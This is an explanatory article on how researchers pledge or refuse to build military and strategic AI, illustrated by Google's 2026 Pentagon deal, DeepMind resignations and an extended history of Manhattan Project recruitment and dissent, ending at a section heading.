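# Scientists' pledges to build strategic AI: how commitments to military-relevant research are made, checked and refused

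## What counts as a scientists' pledge to build strategic AI?

A scientists' pledge to build strategic AI is a public or formal commitment by researchers to help develop artificial intelligence for a state or alliance that wants it mainly for military, intelligence or geopolitical power. Scientists have made similar commitments before, as physicists did when they joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Others have refused, including the eighteen West German physicists who said in the Göttingen declaration of 1957 that they would take no part in making nuclear weapons.

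In AI, public refusals to do military work are much easier to find than public promises to do it. Few researchers announce that they will build military AI for their country. Those who do this work sign an employment contract, accept a grant or take an officer's commission, and any commitment they make is in that paperwork. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a given researcher has promised anything.

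### Strategic, frontier, dual-use and classified

Strategic AI is AI that somebody builds or funds mainly because they expect it to increase a state's military, intelligence or geopolitical power. AI Forge, an American programme, is a clear example. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes it as a forum in which universities, leading AI companies and government security bodies will look for breakthroughs in AI for national security. In DARPA's announcement, an official of the National Science Foundation, a partner in the programme, expected the work to advance AI "for the benefit of U.S. national security and, ultimately, all Americans". The official puts national security before the wider benefit, and that priority makes the programme strategic.

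Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. Models soon lose the label. OpenAI calls its own o3 model "then-frontier" when arguing that the US government should have computing power in place before it needs it. The company's example is researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who ran o3 on a supercomputer there for national security work.

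Something is dual-use when it has both civilian and military applications. *Dual-use export controls*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the EU's export rules, also applies the term to software and technology, and includes researchers among the exporters who may need a permit. For example, physicists build very precise quantum clocks to measure time, and armed forces want them for navigation, as Cattaneo, Tagliacozzo, Yehia and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantum Scientists for Disarmament*, a manifesto against military research in their field.

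Classified work is work under state secrecy, which only people with a security clearance may see or discuss. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* lists three requirements for access in the United States: a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement, and a "need-to-know", meaning that the person's official duties require the information. An engineer who adapts a language model on a secret Pentagon network does classified work, even if the model's original training in an ordinary office was unclassified.

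The four terms overlap, and AI that is frontier and dual-use but not strategic causes a lot of confusion. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, is an example. Google did not build it mainly for the armed forces, so it is not strategic AI, even though the Pentagon may now use it in classified settings. A researcher can therefore add to a country's military power without working on a strategic project.

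### Promising, refusing and asking

The clearest case is a researcher who promises to help build AI for a state. The technology executives whom the US Army commissioned as reserve officers in 2025 come close. They formally committed their skills to a national service, but an officer's oath does not specify a particular system to build.

Other researchers promise to build only if certain conditions are met. Somebody might agree to join a national laboratory only once five hundred colleagues have signed too, or only if the results stay out of weapons. The 2014 sale of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, to Google included a condition of this kind. According to an essay in Transformer, a publication on AI, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis has described a term in the agreement under which "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". The founders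 were committing themselves to a company rather than a state, so this was not a pledge to build strategic AI, but it shows how a condition on use works and how it can fail. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models, including Gemini, for any lawful purpose. DeepMind staff had helped develop those models, according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*.

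Scientists also make the opposite pledge, to refuse military work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), signers promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The page now shows 5,218 signatures, and anyone can sign by typing a name into a form.

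Other statements are requests, though newspapers often report them as refusals. In early 2026, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter about the Pentagon's demands on AI companies. Its key sentence, reproduced in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*, began "We hope our leaders will put aside their differences and stand together". Two months later, hundreds of Google's AI researchers urged their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down classified defence work, as Bloomberg reported in *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Requests can also go to governments. The key sentence of the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, includes the words "We request that the US government".

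Grammar is a fairly reliable way to tell a promise from a request, because the signers of a promise say what they will do themselves, while the signers of a request say what someone else should do. The April letter was a request, so when Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway, employees who had signed the letter broke no promise by staying. A Google employee who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge was in a more awkward position, because that pledge committed the signers themselves.

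Many texts mix pledges, appeals and protests. The signers of the 2018 pledge also call on governments to pass laws against autonomous weapons, and say they are holding themselves to a higher standard because such laws are missing. The signers of the quantum physicists' manifesto "categorically reject" military use of their research, but they do not pledge to decline defence grants or leave projects. They welcome colleagues with military funding into the debate, and their only concrete demand is a public database of military-funded projects at public universities. The manifesto is a protest with a request, and counting its signers as having pledged to refuse would overstate what they did.

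### What makes a commitment binding

A promise binds to the extent that something happens to the person who breaks it.

An oath has force if an institution backs it. An army officer's oath comes with a rank, and military law applies to the officer at least while on duty, whereas a scientist who swears to use knowledge only for good is accountable to their own conscience and their colleagues.

Courts enforce contracts less fully than people tend to assume. An employer can sue over a breach, but British and American courts do not order an employee to keep working, so an engineer who objects to a project can give notice and leave. Contracts are better at restraining speech, though Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left DeepMind in October 2026, talked to the BBC about her reasons despite restrictions in her employment contract, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign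 over AI deals with US military*.

Holding a US security clearance is little evidence that a scientist has agreed to build anything. The *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, which every cleared person signs, creates a duty of secrecy but no duty to work. A signer can resign the next day but still cannot talk about the classified work. That obligation lasts "at all times thereafter" unless an authorised official releases the person in writing. Someone who breaks it can lose the clearance and the job, face a court order or criminal prosecution, and forfeit to the government any money earned from the disclosure. The form preserves existing whistleblower protections, including for reports to Congress and to inspectors general, but it limits how a scientist who stops can explain why.

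Grant conditions influence researchers because breaking them can mean losing money or access. AI Forge will give university researchers computing power and models on the scale of the leading companies, and a researcher who broke the terms would presumably lose both. That threat is stronger for researchers with few alternatives, and Cattaneo and colleagues, who oppose military funding, acknowledge that researchers in many places have very limited options.

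Most open pledges, including the 2018 one, rely only on signers' reputations for enforcement. The 2018 pledge has no court, funder or complaints procedure. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind in June 2026, argues in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that a signer whose employer then supplies the military without restrictions has three honest options: explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, renounce it and say why, or quit. According to Turner, staying silent makes the signer's next commitment less credible. That may well be right, but the penalty is slow and affects only people whose names others remember.

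### Five questions for any pledge

Five questions bring out most of what matters in a pledge: who promises, to whom, what exactly, under which conditions, and with what way out. Consider an invented one, written in the style that such texts usually have:

> We, the undersigned AI researchers and laboratories, will help our country keep its lead in artificial intelligence. We will use our skills on projects that protect the nation. We will do so responsibly and in line with democratic values.

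The first question is who is making the promise. If the head of a laboratory signs on its behalf, it is unclear whether its current doctoral students, or the people it hires next year, owe anything. Real pledges leave this unclear too. When the Future of Life Institute announced the weapons pledge in July 2018, it counted over 160 companies and organisations alongside 2,400 individuals. DeepMind signed as an organisation, which doesn't show what any individual engineer there had agreed to.

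The promise goes to "our country", which could mean the government in office, the armed forces or the public, and these do not always want the same thing. No specific person or body can hold a signer to the promise or release them from it. The American secrecy form is much clearer because it names the parties as the individual and the United States. Cattaneo and colleagues object that no one can guarantee that research done for a liberal democracy will not serve illiberal ends under a later government, and a pledge to "our country" carries over to whoever governs next.

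The wording leaves open what exactly the signers will do. "Put our skills at the service of" covers both an afternoon of advice and ten years of full-time work, and "projects that protect the nation" covers both software that guards hospital networks and software that picks targets. One loose verb can be enough to make a pledge unenforceable. The 2018 signers promised not to "support" autonomous weapons, but the text doesn't define support. Suppose a company sells AI to a military interested in such weapons and has given up its power to restrict how the AI is used. Turner thinks that building AI for that company looks very much like support. A signer can reply that failing to prohibit a weapon in a contract is different from helping to make one. Turner's reading seems more natural to me for someone who improves the model being sold, and weaker for someone elsewhere in the company, but the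 wording doesn't settle either case.

The invented pledge sets two conditions, "responsibly" and "democratic values", but gives no one the job of judging whether they are met. Google's agreement with the Pentagon has a similar weakness. Engadget, citing The Information, reports that the agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to control or veto the government's decisions. The government can therefore meet the condition by deciding that its own oversight is appropriate. The invented pledge also sets no minimum number of signatories, so the first person to sign is bound even if nobody else does.

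It also has no end date, no notice period and no event that would release a signer. The 2018 pledge has none of these. A researcher who signs at twenty-five and changes their mind at forty can only break the pledge or disown it.

A pledge that answered all five questions might read: "Each person named below will work for twelve months on defending government networks, for the national cyber agency, unless the agency moves them to offensive work, and may leave on three months' notice." This is more or less an employment contract, which helps explain why real commitments to build appear much more often in contracts than in open letters.

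### Researcher, employer and state

The researcher, the employer and the state have different interests and powers. A researcher can work, object or leave. An employer owns what its staff make and decides whom to sell it to. A state can buy, and it can also threaten. The advocacy group Common Cause (2026) described how the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a deadline to accept use of its AI for "all lawful purposes". If Anthropic refused, he could label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to tailor its model. Anthropic was willing to work with the Pentagon within limits, but they disagreed over who would set them.

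Researchers also sometimes take public positions that their employers do not. When Anthropic went to court over its treatment, employees of Google and OpenAI, its direct competitors, signed a brief supporting it. Fortune (2026) reported that they signed in a personal capacity. Google filed nothing, according to Turner, who had sent its lawyers several memos suggesting that it should.

Because the parties are separate, an employee can contribute to military work without having agreed to it. A large team trains a general-purpose model. The employer owns the model and later signs a contract with a defence ministry. The ministry then decides how to use it, on networks that neither the employer nor the researcher can see into. No one has to ask the researcher at any step. Turner writes that senior managers had assured him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal, that the company never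 announced the deal internally, and that he learned of it from a group chat shortly before midnight.

Liguori's case shows how far a company's military work can be from what an employee signed up for. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon contract became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned six months later. According to Financial Express, Google responded to the departures by saying that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process and gives employees safe channels for raising concerns, neither of which amounts to employees' consent.

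Staying in a job after learning of a contract is a much weaker act than a pledge, because it includes no undertaking about the future and the employee can end it by resigning. Still, an employee who stays can be seen as accepting the contract to some extent. Gemini's developers could not have agreed to the deal's terms before they existed, but afterwards each of them had a choice, though a hard one, about whether to stay.

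Some DeepMind staff want an explicit term in place of this silence. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists among their demands an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by December 2026 a union election covering some 1,200 people in the London office was approaching, and that organisers hoped to write such a right into a collective agreement. The right would protect an engineer assigned to a military project, but it would do less for one who improves Gemini in general, because that work is put to military use only after Gemini is sold. The staff have also considered "research strikes", in which they would withhold work likely to improve core products such as Gemini, including the second engineer's.

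## How did scientists come to join the wartime weapons laboratories?

Google's AI staff learned of the Pentagon contract after the company had signed it. Most of the physicists who designed the first atomic bombs agreed to the work before they started, and a few bargained over the terms. They did so privately, in letters and hotel rooms. The best-known case of scientists publicly supporting a country at war came a generation earlier.

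### The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three

In October 1914, two months into the First World War, German newspapers printed *The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three* (Wilamowitz, 1914), an appeal "To the Civilized World". The classicist Wilamowitz and ninety-two other scholars, scientists and artists denied that Germany had caused the war, wilfully violated Belgian neutrality or brutalised Louvain, and insisted that the fight against German militarism was a fight against German culture. The last line reads "This we pledge to you with our names and our honor!"

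The signers vouched that Germany would fight to the end as a cultured people. None of them promised to do any war work, and a signer such as the opera composer Engelbert Humperdinck had no control over how the army behaved. The signatures are also a poor guide to who later made weapons. According to the historian Roy MacLeod, the signers included twelve past or future Nobel laureates in science. Among them were the chemist Fritz Haber, who later oversaw German gas attacks, and the theoretical physicist Max Planck, who built no weapons.

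Some signers had not read the text. Einstein (1915), in *To Hendrik A. Lorentz*, told his Dutch colleague that Planck and the chemist Emil Fischer had signed without reading it. The economist Lujo Brentano said that he agreed after somebody pressed him by telegraph, and bitterly regretted it once he saw the wording, according to a newspaper report of the time headed *Tragic Mistake*. The state may also have been involved. Tel Aviv University's *Aufruf an die Kulturwelt* names the head of the German navy's intelligence office as a prime instigator of the text, which looked like a spontaneous outburst to people abroad.

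Planck tried to retract part of the manifesto during the war. In April 1916 a Dutch newspaper printed an open letter from him. Lorentz had persuaded him to revise it because the first draft still described the manifesto as a defence against slander. Planck thought a joint retraction by all ninety-three signatories was impossible. He told Lorentz that his main purpose had been "the unburdening of my conscience", a phrase quoted in the editors' notes to Einstein's letters of 1916.

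Around 1920 Hans Wehberg, a German international lawyer, wrote to the surviving signers of the manifesto. *Tragic Mistake* reports 78 survivors and 55 replies, with 39 expressing regret and 16 standing by the text. The Wanganui Chronicle's *The Kultur Manifesto* (1920) reports that 48 recanted, 16 refused and 17 did not reply, a total higher than its own count of survivors. Accounts from 1921 put the number who expressed regret at about sixty. Since every account gives sixteen holdouts, it is safe to say that most of those who answered were sorry. However, they were answering after a lost war, and some may have regretted the defeat more than the claims. One holdout reread the manifesto sentence by sentence and found that he could still sign all of it.

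The manifesto's signers had hoped to win over colleagues abroad but alienated them. MacLeod describes the manifesto as the point after which Allied and American scientists saw no alternative to all-out war. After the armistice, these scientists kept Germans out of the new international research bodies for years.

### A pact that failed and a letter that worked

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released two or more neutrons, those could split other nuclei, and this chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb.

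Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried since the mid-1930s that a chain reaction could be used in weapons. He had patented the idea then and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, pieced together what he did next from letters and interviews. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships send their fission papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but ask the editors to delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but then agreed to go along with the majority.

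The Americans' pledge was conditional, since they knew they would lose credit if they kept quiet and others did not. Leading British physicists promised support. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and published. He and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They feared losing the money they needed for work on nuclear power. They had also seen a press release wrongly reporting that Americans had already published the same discovery.

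The French paper appeared on 22 April 1939 and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In both Britain and Germany, scientists approached their governments first. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office, and Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry.

Szilard did the same that summer. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, he and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, drove to Albert Einstein's summer house on Long Island on 16 July to ask for help, and Szilard helped to draft the resulting letter to President Roosevelt. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) wrote that it was his duty to tell Roosevelt that a chain reaction might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", and that one such bomb, carried by boat,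 might destroy a whole port. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. He asked for "some permanent contact maintained between the Administration and the group of physicists" and for help with funds.

Einstein's letter made a request to the government. He did not offer to build anything in it, and he never joined the bomb project. Roosevelt received the letter in October through the economist Alexander Sachs and replied on the 19th that he had "convened a Board" to investigate (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939).

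Its practical effect was small at first. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official 1945 account, records the first transfer of money from the Army and Navy as $6,000, in February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone had a budget of several million dollars. A British study was the main reason the government did more. *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026) recounts that a committee in London concluded in mid-1941 that about eleven kilograms of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb, and that the committee's reports strongly influenced American thinking.

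Smyth writes that refugees were prominent because American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they "hardly realized what needed to be done". The refugees also had direct experience of the governments they feared.

### Physicists censor themselves

In the spring of 1940 Szilard was still asking officials to do something about secrecy, and an admiral told him that scientists could impose their own censorship if they wanted it. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, took up the idea. As a member of a National Research Council committee, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His subcommittee would circulate sensitive papers to a few people and withhold them from publication. Authors could eventually publish, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

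In June, a journal printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on the first step towards making plutonium, which later proved to be one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication. Within a few weeks, Breit's committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission. Smyth stresses that the arrangement was "a purely voluntary one".

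Breit had several advantages over Szilard. Germany was overrunning France, so few people still needed persuading. He did not have to win over foreign laboratories one at a time, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through a single journal editor. He also dealt with the problem of credit for withheld papers. Szilard had gone further and suggested paying young physicists extra for papers they held back, arguing that they were giving up more than Fermi was because they had not yet made their names.

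Self-censorship probably did some good. Fermi had measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very small, so cheap graphite could be used in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, and agreed only when George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, asked too. German physicists got the measurement wrong, dropped carbon and depended on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has since argued that German army researchers knew purer graphite could work but thought it too expensive, so withholding Fermi's result may have had less effect.

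In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that research on fission had stopped appearing in American and British journals. He concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb and told Stalin so in a letter.

### Recruiting for Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves took over the American bomb programme in September 1942. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, was soon assembling staff for the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that would design the weapon. In an October letter printed in his *Letters and Recollections* (1980), he recommended "absolutely unscrupulous recruiting of anyone we can lay hands on".

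Recruiting was difficult because many of the best nuclear physicists were already doing war work, especially on radar, and Oppenheimer could tell people very little. According to Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, Oppenheimer began by raiding other projects. He took over a whole group at Princeton whose uranium project had just closed. The group's leader, Robert Wilson, recalled a research team with plenty of spirit and nothing to do: "Like a bunch of professional soldiers, we signed up, en masse". Nobody had told the professor who had been in charge of them, and he complained.

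After that, James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the government's chief science administrators, insisted on getting permission from a physicist's superior before each approach. Oppenheimer then made his case to the physicist directly. If the physicist hesitated, Conant or Groves sent a letter about the importance of making this sacrifice for the war effort.

Oppenheimer tried to recruit 33 physicists, and 15 came. Some of the others were not free to come. John van Vleck could not leave Harvard, even though Conant ran it, and Ernest Lawrence would not release Franz Kurie from his laboratory at Berkeley. Researchers, employers and the state had different interests in 1943 too, although the employers were mostly universities and all of them supported the war.

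People who joined knew in broad terms what they were joining. The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943) gave the laboratory's purpose as "the development and final manufacture of an instrument of war". Oppenheimer had permission to show the letter to anyone he was trying to recruit, so a physicist who read it and then joined had agreed to help make a weapon.

### Rabi, Bacher and the uniforms

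Groves wanted scientists to serve as Army officers, and Oppenheimer at first accepted this. On 30 January 1943 he met several physicists at the Biltmore Hotel in New York, including Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, who both worked on radar at MIT. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the laboratory. According to Bacher's account in Seidel, "it took some time to get it out of" Oppenheimer, and the physicists were horrified by the answer.

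They objected on practical grounds, because a superior in an army can give an order on any question, including a scientific one, and the whole laboratory would have to obey. Bacher and his Cornell colleague Hans Bethe had both dealt with Army officers on radar projects and thought military rules too inflexible for research. Oppenheimer warned Conant that if the laboratory lost the MIT group, "the solidarity of the physicists" would lead others who had already agreed to come to reconsider.

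Groves gave way in part. In the letter of 25 February, he and Conant split the work into two periods. During the first, the laboratory would be "on a strictly civilian basis", under a contract with the University of California. The second would start when large and dangerous experiments began, no earlier than 1 January 1944, and then "the scientific and engineering staff will be composed of commissioned officers". They added that anyone from the first period would have "no obligation" to accept a commission.

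When Bacher accepted the job, he submitted a resignation that would take effect "on the day it became a military project". He explained this forty years later in *Robert Bacher's Interview* (Sherwin, 1983), correcting Sherwin's recollection that he had said he would walk out the day he had to put on a uniform. The pledge was about as clear as a conditional pledge can be, because it had one condition, anybody could see whether it had been met, and Bacher would not have had to win an argument to leave.

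He never had to. January 1944 passed without Groves raising the matter again, and the recruited scientists stayed civilians, though soldiers worked alongside them. Rabi turned down a post, partly because of the uniforms and partly because, as he told Oppenheimer, he did not want a bomb to be "the culmination of three centuries of physics" (Powers, 1988, *Rabi*). He served as a consultant instead.

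The physicists had bargaining power in early 1943 because Groves needed these particular people, they had other important work, and they raised the issue before moving. They used that power to protect the way they worked. Groves and Conant's letter left control of the project with a committee of two science administrators, a general and an admiral, and gave scientists no say over whether, where or against whom to use the bomb. Bacher's resignation depended on who ran the laboratory, and he set no condition about Germany.

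### The race that was not close

Most physicists gave fear of a German bomb as their main reason for starting. In June 1945, a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, still called it "the main motivation" in their report, in a passage reprinted by Grimm Gallery. The fear was reasonable in 1939, because Germans had discovered fission, Germany had access to uranium and good physicists, and no one outside the country knew what they were doing.

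Germany never came close to building a bomb. Early in 1942 the German army judged that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and handed the research back to civilians. Small civilian teams continued the work but never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. After the war the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists, and most reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief.

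A few people on the Allied side doubted early on that Germany would build a bomb. Bacher told Sherwin that by 1943 he thought a German bomb was not very likely. He had seen intelligence on captured radar sets showing that German industry was making do with fewer types of vacuum tube. A country that had to economise on tubes was unlikely to be building the enormous plants a bomb requires. Bacher was speaking forty years later, but the detail about the tubes makes his account more believable than a general claim of early doubt would be.

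In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found German papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany's work on an atomic bomb was still at an early stage. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around then because the threat of a German bomb had been his reason for working there, but hardly anyone followed him.

The findings were secret, so many of his colleagues may not have known about them. Franck's group wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" until "the last day of the European war". For them the German threat ended in May 1945, not November 1944. That may explain why they stayed for those six months, but nearly everyone also stayed on after Germany surrendered.

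### Why they stayed

In a speech to the Los Alamos scientists on 2 November 1945, which the laboratory republished as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), Oppenheimer tried to explain why they had joined. He put fear of the enemy first, though he said it "wore off a little" once it was clear that the war would be won anyway. Some people were curious or wanted adventure. Others thought that the world should find out what was possible while the horror of war was still fresh, or that the United States was the country least likely to misuse the weapon. Oppenheimer said he had probably used all of these arguments himself. He then set these arguments aside and called the work "an organic necessity", adding, "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing."

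This is false as a description of scientists. Rabi declined to join Los Alamos, Felix Bloch resigned from it to work on radar, and Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission, refused to work on the bomb at all. But the description does convey how the work felt to many of those who stayed. Rotblat later wrote that the reason colleagues gave him most often was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

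Momentum seems to me the best explanation for why scientists stayed, partly because of the timing. In April 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from a reactor would go off too early in the simple gun-type bomb the laboratory had planned. As Nagamiya describes, Los Alamos had to abandon that design. Its scientists turned to the much harder problem of implosion, squeezing a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives. They were busiest in the months when the German threat was fading. Nobody had set a date for reconsidering the work, and Richard Feynman, then a young theorist there, told the BBC in 1981 that he had joined because of Germany but had not thought to reconsider when Germany was beaten.

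Loyalty mattered more than is usually recognized, at least among the Americans. Bacher told Sherwin that the war in the Pacific "looked like a dreadful thing", but that his colleagues from Europe mostly saw the war as the one against Germany. Germany's surrender in May 1945 gave a physicist with friends or brothers fighting Japan no reason to leave.

Compartmentalisation, the rule that people should know only what their own task requires, explains the behaviour of the factory workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, most of whom had no idea what they were making. It explains the behaviour of the physicists at Los Alamos less well. They knew they were building a bomb, and Oppenheimer had insisted on open discussion among them. Edward Condon, his first deputy, resigned within weeks over Groves's secrecy rules. Those rules still kept many scientists from learning news about the enemy, the information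 they most needed to judge whether the work was still necessary.

Of the explanations for why scientists joined, hopes for the post-war order deserve the most suspicion, because people can use them to justify almost any weapon as a contribution to peace. But some people held these hopes sincerely. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr visited Los Alamos and argued that the bomb would force nations to cooperate. Wilson had organised a meeting there on what the bomb would mean for the world. He recalled Oppenheimer arguing that the war must not end with the bomb still secret, because the new United Nations would then be planning for peace without knowing about it.

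Oppenheimer warned that what people say about their motives may not be adequate. He was speaking three months after Hiroshima, when everyone in the room had a reason to want a good explanation.

### Attempts to influence how the bomb would be used

The scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of their work on the project by early 1945 and had time to think about what came next. In April, Franck wrote that the secrecy rules would become intolerable if they set "our conscience as citizens and human beings" against the oath they had taken, according to the American Physical Society.

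On 11 June a committee of seven, chaired by Franck and including Szilard, finished a report to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. They argued that other countries would soon have the bomb too, since its basic physics was common knowledge, and that safety therefore depended on international control. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such control required, and proposed showing the weapon to the world first, in a desert or on a barren island.

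Franck took the report to Washington, failed to see Stimson and left it with an aide. On 16 June a panel of four senior scientists (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton) told Stimson's advisers that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Fermi and Szilard, who had argued about secrecy since 1939, disagreed on this too (*Fermi and Szilard*, 2002).

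On 12 July Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, polled 150 of its scientists on what to do with the bomb. Compton and Daniels published the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1948.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapons in the way "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender at minimum human cost" to American forces | 23 | 15% |
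| "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then a renewed chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| "Give an experimental demonstration in this country, with representatives of Japan present", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| "Withhold military use of the weapons, but make public experimental demonstration of their effectiveness" | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

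Only about one in seven respondents gave the military a free hand, and even fewer opposed any military use. The middle three rows add up to 83 per cent, but that may not be the share who wanted a demonstration, because the most popular option is ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" might mean a bomb on an empty stretch of coast, on a naval base or on a city, and the respondents had only a few minutes to decide what it meant.

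Meanwhile, Szilard was collecting signatures on a petition to President Truman. An early version attracted opposition, so he softened it. The final text, dated 17 July, carried about 70 names. The signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility before deciding. Szilard also sent the petition to Edward Teller at Los Alamos, but Teller did not circulate it and later said Oppenheimer had dissuaded him.

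The petition went through official channels, as the rules required. Compton forwarded it to the Army on 24 July with the poll results, noting that he also preferred the poll's most popular option. The order to bomb Japan went out the next day. Groves held the papers until 1 August, then sent them to Stimson's office, which filed them. Truman was away at the Potsdam conference and never saw them. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

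Officials considered the Franck committee's main proposal and rejected it, while the petition to President Truman never reached him. In 1943 a handful of physicists had changed the Army's plans because the Army could not start without them. By July 1945 the work was done, so the seventy scientists who signed the petition could no longer gain influence by refusing to work.

### Germany and the Soviet Union

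American physicists who refused usually did other work instead. Refusing could have worse consequences elsewhere, although experiences in Germany varied. Harteck and Groth had suggested a bomb without being asked, and after war broke out the army called up physicists such as Werner Heisenberg for uranium research. Younger men had a good reason to take part whatever they thought of the regime, because the work kept them away from the front. Yet Max von Laue, a Nobel laureate who openly disliked the Nazis, stayed out of the uranium project without going to prison.

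In the Soviet Union the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, ran the bomb programme from 1945. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's most famous physicists, quarrelled with him and asked Stalin to let him leave the programme. Stalin agreed, but Kapitsa lost his institute the following year and spent years doing experiments at his country house. Lev Landau, who had been in prison before the war, did calculations for the bomb because he thought it would protect him, and stopped once Stalin died. His participation was not a commitment like Bacher's.

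### How far the comparison with AI goes

Supporters and critics of a national AI programme are both likely to bring up the Manhattan Project, and parts of the comparison are sound. Physicists urged a government that had not asked for the bomb to build it, because they feared a rival they knew very little about. Once the programme was large, people kept working on it after the rival had dropped out. A researcher who joins a strategic AI project today because another country might succeed first could ask what evidence would show that the other country won't, and who would be allowed to see that evidence.

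In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of American law, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the secrecy of 1940 as the start of a tradition that led to the Atomic Energy Act, and consider whether the government could classify dangerous AI research in the same way. They expect difficulty in court, because American judges presume that banning publication in advance is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Secrecy would also be harder to maintain in practice, because Breit needed only a few editors to cooperate, while AI researchers can quickly put papers online themselves.

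The comparison with AI is weakest on ownership. The American government paid for the bomb, owned it and was its only possible user. Private companies build frontier AI and fund much of it by selling access to businesses and the public, with the armed forces as one customer among many. Because Groves controlled the project, he could promise Oppenheimer's recruits a civilian laboratory, whereas a defence official today cannot promise an engineer much about how a company will run its research.

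Commercial use also makes it less clear what a researcher has agreed to, as it did for Gemini's developers, whereas nobody at Los Alamos could have mistaken implosion for mainly civilian work. Radar is arguably a closer wartime parallel to AI. It was a family of devices that engineers kept improving, the armed forces used it for many purposes, and airlines and shipping companies wanted it afterwards. Rabi stayed at MIT to work on radar, and Bloch left Los Alamos to do so.

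AI also has no single finished weapon. Szilard's petition is dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first atomic test, and he knew which decision he was trying to influence and who would make it. Companies release new AI models every few months, and armed forces adopt them gradually in planning, surveillance, logistics and the choice of targets. A researcher who wants a say in how the military uses AI has no comparable moment to aim for, and has to raise the matter before taking the job or keep raising it while doing the work.

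## What did scientists achieve by refusing weapons work before AI?

Before AI, individual scientists who refused weapons work did not stop or noticeably delay any weapon. Governments usually had other people to do the job, and because of secrecy, few colleagues heard about the refusal. Collective refusals attracted far more attention, but it is hard to show that the best-known ones, in West Germany in 1957 and the United States in 1985–86, changed what those governments built.

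### Lise Meitner

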